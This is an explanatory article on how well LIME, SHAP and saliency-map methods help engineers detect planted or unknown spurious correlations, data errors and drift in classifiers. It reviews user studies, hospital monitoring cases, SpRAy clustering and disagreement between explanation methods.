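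In interviews for *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, engineering graduate students saw that a classifier of hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review. All the reviews were of hotels in Chicago, so the word might reflect how people write about a stay they have only imagined, or it might be useless for detecting fake reviews of hotels in New York. All 12 students who studied selected examples were confused about why the highlighted words counted as genuine or deceptive, and they made up reasons to help them remember the words.

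## Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects?

In the wolf and husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues knew the fault in advance. An engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know whether it has a fault, or what the fault is. Julius Adebayo and co-authors ran two sets of controlled tests closer to this situation. They trained models with known faults, computed explanations, and asked people whether they would recommend the models.

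### Four planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers. One was a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained classifier then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo forest into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. For the other three faults, they mislabelled 10% of the training images, reset a trained network's weights to random values (as a software bug might), and tested models on inputs unlike their training data, such as pictures of clothing given to a model that had learned handwritten digits.

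The main comparisons covered 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. Each method produced a saliency map, which shows feature attributions as a heatmap over the image. Expected Gradients also comes with the SHAP software, but like most of the others it uses gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the fault is a spurious background, the ideal map puts all its weight on the background and none on the animal. LIME and KernelSHAP both exposed this fault. LIME's maps had a similarity of 0.59 to the ideal and KernelSHAP's 0.58, while the best method reached 0.70. On a more lenient standard, which took account of each method's own map of the empty background, LIME scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP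 0.78.

The maps did not expose the wrong labels, because an image's map looked much the same whether the model had learned that image with the right label or the wrong one (similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods). Several methods that alter how a network passes signals backwards also produced nearly the same map after the weights in the upper layers were reset to random values, but LIME and SHAP were among the methods that did better on this test.

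Unfamiliar inputs were hard to detect by looking at the heatmaps. For pictures of clothing, a bird-and-dog classifier's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.72 to those from a model trained on clothing, with both LIME and KernelSHAP. The two models' rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated, but a person could easily miss that by eye.

### What the testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality-assurance testers at a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

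The maps came from three gradient-based methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The researchers chose these to represent larger groups of methods, and they grouped LIME and SHAP with Gradient because they regarded both as approximating it. This is a reason to expect similar results with LIME and SHAP, but the study did not show participants explanations from either.

| Fault | Did the computed maps expose it? | Testers' decision | What testers relied on |
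|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Yes, including LIME and KernelSHAP | Unsure (median ratings 2, 2 and 3) | Maps that highlighted an unexpected part |
| Wrong labels | No | Rejected (1, 2 and 1) | Wrong predictions |
| Reset weights | With some methods | Rejected | Wrong predictions |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Not by eye | Rejected | Wrong predictions |

The ratings are for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, in that order. A sound model got 4, 4 and 3.

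The testers could recognise dog breeds, so they could detect three of the faults from wrong predictions, without any explanation. The spurious background was harder to detect, because each breed had the same background in the test photographs as in training, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees, and the model could still name the breeds correctly. Only the maps gave evidence of this fault, and most testers said the maps did not highlight the part they had expected. Some recommended the model anyway, and with Integrated Gradients its average rating was slightly higher than the sound model's (3.05 against 2.81). No group judged the predictions without maps, so the study can't show how much the maps lowered anyone's rating.

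### Confirming a fault and discovering one

These testers did not know which faults to expect, but the images they inspected all contained the spurious backgrounds. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) focus on engineers who do not know what a model's fault is. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays and has not been told that it relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images.

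If she suspected the tag, she could confirm the fault in four steps:

1. Collect X-rays that have the tag, or paste it onto others.
2. Choose the diagnosis that the tag might signal.
3. Compute explanations of the model's output for that diagnosis.
4. Check whether the tag gets a high score.

To discover the fault without suspecting it, she needs several things to go right:

1. The X-rays she inspects include some with the tag.
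2. She explains the output for the diagnosis that the tag signals.
3. The method gives the tag a high score, in a form she can see.
4. She notices it and realises that it has no medical meaning.
5. She correctly concludes that the model relies on the tag in general.

The last step matters because, as *ExSum* (2022) points out, a claim that a model relies on a watermark applies to every image containing it, not only the few someone has inspected. The first step can fail by chance. If 2% of X-rays had the tag, a random sample of ten would include none with the tag 82% of the time.

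She might instead notice something odd in explanations of X-rays without the tag, but this is difficult. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on images with an artificial patch. When it misclassified an image without the patch, the saliency method Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause, because the patch was not there to highlight. LIME has the same limitation with images, since it scores only the parts an image contains. SHAP can score a feature's absence, but only if the background data include that feature.

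### X-rays with a hospital tag

Adebayo and colleagues measured both tasks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class the signal marked. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

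They tested four attribution methods, all gradient-based, along with one that measures reliance on a concept the user names (TCAV) and one that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. They did not test LIME or SHAP. These are the similarity scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the model had to judge the age of the bones:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
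|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row shows how well the maps confirm a known fault. The scores are fairly high except for the blurred background, where they fall to between 0.13 and 0.21. So the maps failed to confirm that fault even when the researchers knew where to look.

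The middle row represents an engineer who sees only untagged images. A high score means that the faulty model's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert her, although three of the four scores count as weak similarity on their own scale. The maps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with, and she would not know from a difference alone to look for a tag.

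The bottom row shows false alarms. The tag hardly affected the sound model's output, yet the model's maps still highlighted it. An engineer who suspected the tag could see it highlighted and reject a good model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the use of this similarity index. On their toy images, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for a known fault, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. They proposed training a program to judge from one heatmap whether a model was faulty. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models, used 70 of each to train the program, and tested it on the rest. With Integrated Gradients, the program was right 99% to 100% of the time for pictures of 3D shapes and 72% to 83% for simpler shapes. It succeeded even on some heatmaps in which the researchers saw nothing a person could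 use.

Information about a fault can therefore be present in a heatmap without being visible. But the program learned from 70 models with the same planted artefact, and an engineer who could supply such models would already know what the fault was.

### Participants who did not know what to look for

For the human part of the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, this time with a control group that saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

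| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. Explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop a release. The training-image ranking lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Among informed participants, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Those who used SmoothGrad, the only feature attribution method in the experiment, were undecided even after a warning.

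### Testing a suspicion

Adebayo and colleagues do see a use for attributions when an engineer already has a hypothesis. They advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class it might indicate, and relying on the result only if the signal is visible. People who know the data often have such suspicions. For instance, a radiologist may know that one hospital treats most of the severe cases and marks its images.

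Known errors can also suggest where to look for a fault. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used SHAP to study why a phishing detector built on the language model Gemma misjudged emails. The scores for individual pieces of text pointed to a brittle rule based on stylistic formatting. The researchers were explaining predictions they knew to be wrong, so they didn't have to rely on a random sample containing the fault.

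The main objection is that an engineer with a hypothesis can often test it without an explanation. If she suspects that a model relies on a tag in the X-ray, she can paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes, which is how Adebayo and colleagues established that their models were faulty. This test also gives stronger evidence than an explanation does. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for a class of methods including SHAP, a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. Explanations are more useful for suggesting what to test, or when the suspected feature is hard to add or remove.

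LIME and SHAP also have their own weaknesses as tools for finding unsuspected faults. In tests on networks whose relevant features were known, *AttributionLab* (2023) found that the faithfulness of LIME's explanations depended on how it divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, identified the relevant features but often failed to show whether they raised or lowered the output.

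### Newer tests of LIME and SHAP

Researchers have barely tested whether people can use LIME or SHAP to discover a fault in a model that nobody suspected. Most of the newer work examines the scores these methods produce without asking anyone to judge a model.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so the watermark was unrelated to the animal. The classifier trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was uninformative.

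The researchers explained both classifiers with five methods, including GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP. All five gave a watermarked area about twice the average importance for both classifiers. For GradientSHAP, the presence of a watermark accounted for 68% of the variation in that area's importance, and the difference between the two classifiers accounted for only 2%. When the researchers reversed the number code for colours, so that dark pixels had high values, GradientSHAP gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although the pictures looked the same.

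An engineer using GradientSHAP here would have seen the watermark highlighted and correctly suspected the first classifier, but would have suspected the second for the same reason. Clark and colleagues did not test LIME or KernelSHAP. Both methods remove parts of the image, so they may be less sensitive to brightness.

SHAP has also done poorly when the evidence is the absence of something. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied it to internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, as the model classified sentences by sentiment. They compared pairs of sentences that differed by a small edit. SHAP's attributions identified an added sentiment signal with an AUROC of 0.792, but a removed one with only 0.520, which is close to guessing.

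*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an earlier test in which Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words as shortcuts for text classifiers. How well attribution methods worked varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the methods' settings.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people LIME and SHAP plots of biased models. Those who saw SHAP force plots, which draw the scores as arrows pushing the prediction up or down, perceived the most bias (15.0 on the study's scale) and trusted the models least (45.8). LIME plots scored 14.2 for perceived bias and 50.2 for trust. People who saw curves of how the prediction changes as one feature varies perceived the least bias (10.5) and trusted the models most (58.3). The choice of plot therefore affects whether people notice a bias, but these figures compare the plots only with each other, not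 with giving no explanation.

An engineer can also pool explanations across a dataset, so that finding a fault depends less on picking the right examples by luck. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) did this with SHAP scores for a water-quality model. The columns that defined the label, and copies of them, accounted for 99.7% of the total importance, revealing a leak that the model's accuracy had hidden.

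## Checking explanations in bulk: hospital records and driver videos

An engineer who inspects only a few explanations can miss a rare fault, even if submodular pick chooses which ones. The engineer can instead explain every prediction in a dataset and look for patterns across the explanations. A set of attributions examined together like this is a saliency batch. It can contain image heatmaps or SHAP values for the rows of a table, and the approach works much better for tables.

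In a table, a column means the same thing in every row. If a hospital model's explanations give "age" a score for each patient, an engineer can average those scores, plot them or track them over time, and the result is always about age. A pixel has no such fixed meaning, because the middle pixel may be part of a face in one photograph and part of a tree in the next.

### Ranking features by their average SHAP value

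The usual summary of a table's explanations ranks each feature by the average size of its SHAP values, ignoring their signs:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Here $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ in row $i$, and $n$ is the number of rows. Suppose a feature has a SHAP value of +0.4 for one patient and −0.4 for another. The plain average is zero, so the feature would look unused even though it changed both predictions. The average of the absolute values is 0.4, which shows that the feature affected the predictions but not that it raised one and lowered the other.

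The average also doesn't show how common an effect is. A feature that scores 0.04 for each of 100 patients has the same average as one that scores 4 for a single patient and zero for the other 99. An engineer would want to know about that patient, who may have a rare disease or a typing error in their record.

SHAP summary plots keep this information. Each feature has its own row, and each person in the data is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that person, so dots to the right of zero mark people whose predictions the feature raised. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. The colour shows the value of the feature itself, from blue for low to red for high. If a row has red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, high values of the feature raise the prediction.

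Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), the final version of their work on TreeSHAP. Their model predicted the risk of death for 14,407 Americans from a health survey that began in the 1970s. Age ranked first and sex second. Being a man added about 0.6 to the logarithm of the risk, the same as being seven years older. Blood protein ranked low, but its row had a long tail of red dots on the right, which shows that a high level was among the main reasons for a few people's high predicted risk. Many other medical measurements had similar tails to the right and none had a long tail to the left, so in this model an abnormal measurement could greatly raise a person's predicted risk, but no measurement could lower it by as much.

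### What developers read into a ranking

In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues studied how developers use these rankings. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and it included Scott Lundberg, SHAP's main author. They interviewed ten developers experienced with explanation tools, all of whom used the ranking by average absolute value. The developers used it to check that the top features made sense, to decide which features to study further and to describe the model to colleagues. Several knew that the average could hide rare but large effects.

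The researchers then compared this ranking with three others, using one model that predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year and another that predicted the risk of death.

| Ranking by | How to calculate it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute value | Average size of the feature's scores | The default in the SHAP software. Capital gains came third in the income model |
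| Range | Highest score minus lowest score | Capital losses rose from eighth place to second because of a few extreme cases |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | White blood cell count stayed high in the mortality model, but red blood cell count did not |
| Frequency in the top three | Share of people for whom the feature had one of the three largest scores | Capital gains were in the top three for only 20% of people, and weekly working hours for 34% |

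Capital gains had a higher average than working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but working hours were a leading reason for more people's predictions. A developer who saw only the default ranking could wrongly think that capital gains mattered for almost everyone.

Seven of the ten developers came back for a second interview. They first explored a model with the default ranking, a summary plot and a scatter plot for each feature, and then with all four rankings. With the default ranking, most described the model by its top three to five features. After seeing the other rankings, they became less sure of their descriptions. Five looked for features that the rankings placed differently, either to learn something new about the model or to start debugging it. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and suggested missing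 or mistyped values.

The summary plot had contained most of this information from the start, but the developers did not notice it. They also worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in a normal working day. The study shows that experienced users can mistake a single ranking for a description of the whole model. It can't show whether the extra rankings help developers find more faults, because it had no planted faults and no comparison group.

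### Finding the features behind a model's errors

SHAP can also explain a model's error. Once engineers know the true outcome of a case, they can calculate the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, for each subset of known features. The Shapley value divides the change in loss among the features. A negative score means the feature made the prediction more accurate.

The fraud alert from the first section is an example, with squared error as the loss. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the loss falls from 0.81 with no features known to 0.09 with all three known. The new device and the foreign address each get a score of −0.32, and the large amount gets −0.08. If the payment turns out to be genuine, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.49, and the scores are +0.21, +0.21 and +0.06. One payment is little evidence of whether a feature is useful, because even a good feature sometimes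 makes a prediction worse. But over thousands of payments, a useful feature should have a negative average score. If the average starts to rise, something has changed in the data or in the world.

Lundberg and colleagues tested this on a hospital model that predicted how long medical procedures would take, using records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year of data and treated the next three years as if the model were in service. For each feature, they could then plot its SHAP contribution to the model's loss over time, which they called a monitoring plot. They reported three problems.

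The researchers introduced one of the problems deliberately. Partway through the three years, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software bug. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall loss, probably because the two rooms account for a small share of the procedures, but the monitoring plot for room 6 clearly showed when it began.

The next problem, which nobody had known about, appeared in the plot for general anaesthesia as a spike in error soon after the simulated release. The researchers traced it to a temporary fault in the configuration of the hospital's electronic records, which had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures.

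The remaining problem came from changes in treatment rather than a data error. The feature recording whether a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first made the model's predictions more accurate, but the benefit slowly disappeared, and by the end the feature was making them worse. New technology and staffing changes had altered how long it took to treat the condition by ablation (destroying small areas of heart tissue), so the pattern the model had learned was no longer true.

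The blank anaesthesia field is better evidence than the swapped rooms, because the researchers did not know about it when they drew the plot. They only had to notice that one named feature had begun to cause errors, whereas Adebayo's participants had to notice a strange pattern in a heatmap. But the test used old records, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a team would face in daily work. With 2,185 features, nobody could look at every plot each week, so the team would need software to pick out the ones that had changed.

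This kind of monitoring also requires the true outcomes. A hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends, but a bank may wait weeks for a customer to report a fraud, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was genuine.

### Comparing the explanations of two groups

Explaining the predictions themselves does not require outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, uses such explanations to check whether a model treats groups of people differently. An auditor computes Shapley values for each person's prediction, then trains a second classifier to predict, for example, the person's gender from those values alone. If the classifier does better than chance, features contribute differently to the model's predictions for men and women.

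This can reveal differences that cancel out in the predictions. Suppose one feature adds 0.4 to women's scores and another subtracts 0.4, while neither affects men's scores. Men and women then get the same average prediction, so comparing outcomes reveals no problem. The second classifier can tell them apart because it receives each feature's contribution as a separate input.

The standard is strict. If men and women differ in a feature relevant to the decision, such as work experience, their explanations may differ even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. The auditor still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

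Ferrara's method is a fairness audit, but engineers could adapt it to monitor a model in service. They could train the second classifier to tell this month's explanations from those of the month before release. If it succeeded, the engineers would know, before any outcomes arrived, that the explanations for the model's predictions had changed. This would not show whether the predictions had become less accurate.

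### A hundred million frames of drivers' faces

Images are harder to summarise. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), an interview study of how organisations use explanations, reports that a company found this when detecting facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers used heatmaps from gradient-based methods rather than LIME or SHAP. On very small datasets, the heatmaps helped them work out why the model had detected a smile where there was none. They could also check whether correct detections relied on the mouth.

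The engineers could review the heatmaps for one video, but the company had 100 million frames. Viewing them all at one second each would take more than three years without a break. Averaging the heatmaps did not help. The company's vice president of AI thought heatmaps combined across videos contained little information, and Bhatt and colleagues call aggregating pixel scores meaningless.

The same pixel may fall on the driver's mouth in one frame and on the window in another, so averaging over many frames produces a blur around where faces usually appear.

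Such a blur could easily hide a fault that the company encountered in another of its models, which was supposed to detect raised cheeks but relied on the mouth instead. The company had trained this model on the same videos as the smile detector, with different labels. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth was a good clue in the training data. It would cause errors whenever a driver smiled without raising their cheeks, or squinted without smiling. The mouth and cheeks are close together, so an average heatmap might look much the same whichever the model used.

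Averaging heatmaps is not always meaningless, however. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of a classifier that recognised horses in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The average was bright in the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a source tag naming the website they came from. Averaging worked here because the tag was always in roughly the same place.

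Engineers can also average over named parts of the image. The same researchers had a rectangle marking each object in their photographs, and they compared the positive scores outside and inside it:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive score per pixel outside the object}}{\text{average positive score per pixel inside the object}}$$

A high value means that the classifier relied mainly on the background. Each image becomes a row in a table, and "inside the object" means the same thing in every row. The driver-video company could similarly have used face-tracking software to find the mouth and cheeks in each frame, then added up the scores in each region. But an engineer would first have to think of measuring the mouth, so this method is better for testing a suspicion than for discovering a fault.

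### Clustering heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis

The company also considered grouping similar heatmaps into clusters. Engineers would not have to name the important regions in advance, but would still have to look at each cluster and work out what it showed. Lapuschkin and colleagues had developed such a method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

They applied it to two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model, and the other was a neural network. Their average precision on horses, which measures how well they ranked photographs with horses above the rest, was almost the same (80.5% and 81.6%). Nothing in these scores suggested that they recognised horses differently.

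SpRAy has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of interest, such as all those with horses. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and passes it back layer by layer. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, until the whole output has been divided among the pixels.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size. Here they became grids of 20 by 20, and other sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
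3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most, and use the links to sort the heatmaps into clusters.
4. Check how many clusters are clearly separate.
5. Draw the heatmaps as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together, so that a person can inspect the clusters. This step is optional.

Steps 3 and 4 use a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they do not. In its simplest form, the method then computes

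$$L = D - W$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of $L$, a set of numbers that describe its structure, show how the heatmaps are grouped. If the heatmaps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the engineer looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump, known as an eigengap.

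For the neural network's horse heatmaps, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had jumps after the third and fourth. Its four clusters corresponded to photographs in which it relied on:

- the horse and rider
- hurdles and other parts of a riding competition
- the source tag in upright photographs
- the source tag in wide photographs.

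About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed it from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits prove that the classifier relied on the tag, which the heatmaps alone could only suggest. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years without noticing the tag.

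The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting individual heatmaps, so SpRAy did not discover it. Their stronger example is the neural network's heatmaps of aeroplanes, which also formed clearly separate clusters. In one cluster, the network relied on the borders of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the software filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue, which the network had learned to associate with them. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. When they changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed strongly.

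For the horse photographs, SpRAy split the source tag between two clusters, probably because shrinking upright and wide photographs to the same square moved or stretched the tag differently. The method compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best for things that stay in one place, such as tags and borders. A driver's mouth moves around the frame, so its heatmaps could end up in many clusters.

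### Repeating the analysis, and using it with LIME or SHAP

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger collections by using the intermediate results of the clustering to draw two-dimensional maps that people could explore by eye. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes three packages that compute attributions, analyse them across a dataset and display the results, so engineers no longer have to write these programs themselves.

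A recent test found SpRAy less dependable when data are scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained image classifiers on datasets with strong spurious correlations and used SpRAy to identify the images with the misleading feature. In one dataset, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. A smile detector trained on this dataset was right for 94% of validation images with the same pattern, but for only 51% of test images in which the watermark was unrelated to smiling.

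SpRAy gave no usable results for four of the nine versions of the datasets, including one of the two with smiling faces. In some of the others, the researchers found the right clusters only after trying many settings, and they doubted that someone unaware of the misleading feature could have found them. The conditions were deliberately hard. Most datasets had only 1,000 images, and a class could have as few as eight training images without the usual pattern. A cluster of eight heatmaps is much easier to miss than one containing a large part of the horse photographs.

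Delzer and Bender point out that SpRAy could in theory use any attribution method. Steps 2 to 5 only need a grid of scores for each image, and LIME or SHAP can supply one. The main obstacle for images is time. LIME needed ten minutes per image for the Inception network, and at that rate explaining the whole PASCAL collection would take 69 days. LIME also divides each photograph into patches of different shapes and generates its altered copies at random, so two heatmaps could differ even if the model used the same evidence. Delzer and Bender add that scores for a network's deeper layers, which usually capture concepts better than pixels, can give better results. LIME and KernelSHAP are model-agnostic, so they can't produce these scores in their usual form.

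Clustering is much easier with SHAP values for tabular data. Every value is in the same units as the model's output, so an engineer does not have to decide how a year of age compares with a unit of blood pressure. Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in their mortality data by their SHAP values and found subgroups with distinct risk factors.

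## Different explanations for the same prediction

Averaging or clustering explanations is useful only if the scores depend mainly on the model. But the scores also depend on the explanation method and its settings, so two engineers can get different lists of features for the same prediction from the same model.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists, 84% of whom regularly came across explanations that disagreed. The interviewees counted it as disagreement if two methods chose different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. The researchers turned these answers into measures that run from 0 to 1. Suppose two methods explain a prediction that a borrower will default, and an engineer compares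 their top four features:

| Position | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age (raises risk) | Age (lowers risk) |
| 2 | Debt (raises risk) | Income (lowers risk) |
| 3 | Income (lowers risk) | Debt (raises risk) |
| 4 | Savings (lowers risk) | Rent (raises risk) |

The lists share three of their four features, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only age has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25. Debt and income have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.5. No feature has both the same position and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. Two other measures compare the order of a whole set of features. One of them, rank correlation, is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

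The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. The researchers drew either enough samples that more would hardly have changed the explanations, or far more than earlier work recommended. Random noise is therefore unlikely to account for most of the disagreement.

One of their models was a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used by US courts, would rate a defendant as high risk. The researchers compared six methods in pairs. For 14 of the 15 pairs, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. Feature agreement looked better, but it was a lenient test here because the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and two lists chosen at random would share 71% of their features on average.

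The methods disagreed more for a model that sorted sentences from news articles by topic. Among the top 11 words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. With photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, shared 95% of their top patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

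### How practitioners chose an explanation

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people with data science experience, about half of whom had taken part in the interviews, five pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was in the pair. They chose Gradient times Input, the least popular method, 7.0% of the time when it was in the pair.

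A third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it had appeared. Another 32% cited a better fit with the participant's intuition, and 23% cited the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Fourteen participants had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

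Choosing between explanations by intuition is a particular problem for engineers who are looking for faults. The explanations of the wolf and husky classifier were useful because they looked wrong. If another method had highlighted the animals' faces, an engineer who preferred the more sensible explanation would have discarded the evidence of the fault. One participant in the COMPAS study noticed that Gradient times Input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. This is a better response than choosing the most intuitive explanation, because an engineer can then test the data for bias.

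Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the fraud alert in the first section, LIME gave the new device 0.322 and SHAP gave it 0.267, and each score was correct under its method's definition. Krishna and colleagues advise engineers to decide what they want an explanation to do, then choose the method that does it best.

### LIME's random samples and kernel width

LIME can also give different explanations for the same prediction each time it is run, because it draws its altered copies at random. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this with a random forest that used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Patel repeatedly explained the predictions for 120 people, changing only the random numbers.

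Age's share of the total score typically changed by 0.44 percentage points between two runs of LIME and by 0.09 between two runs of KernelSHAP. The rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, and with either method the top three features were usually the same in both runs. LIME was therefore less stable, but someone who read only the top of the list would rarely have noticed. KernelSHAP had the advantage of using more model inputs. It combined 1,500 subsets of features with 40 background rows, which makes 60,000 inputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000.

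More samples reduce the random variation, but they do not remove the effect of the kernel width, $\sigma$, which sets how much distant copies count. The fraud alert shows this without any random sampling. The model and the payment stay the same in every row below:

| LIME's weight for each feature turned off | New device | Foreign address | Large amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth (narrow kernel) | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.091 |
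| Halves (as in the first section) | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.072 |
| Stays the same (very wide kernel) | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.063 |

With a narrow kernel, the new device's score mostly reflects its large effect when the address is also foreign. A wide kernel gives as much weight to payments with a domestic address, where the effect is much smaller. No width is correct for every purpose. A narrow kernel describes the model close to this payment, but if the copies are random, most get almost no weight, so the fit depends on a few copies and varies more between runs.

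### Grouping ages into ranges

Patel mainly wanted to know what happens to explanations when a data pipeline groups a number into ranges, as many do. Patel trained the forest on exact ages, froze it, and then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range. Patel used three, five or ten ranges, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three ranges of equal width, for example, the forest received an age of 29.2 for everyone younger than 41.3.

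Patel compared how much grouping changed age's score with how much rerunning the same method changed it. A ratio above 1 means that grouping had the larger effect.

| Ranges | KernelSHAP ratio | LIME ratio | Predictions that changed class | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 52% |
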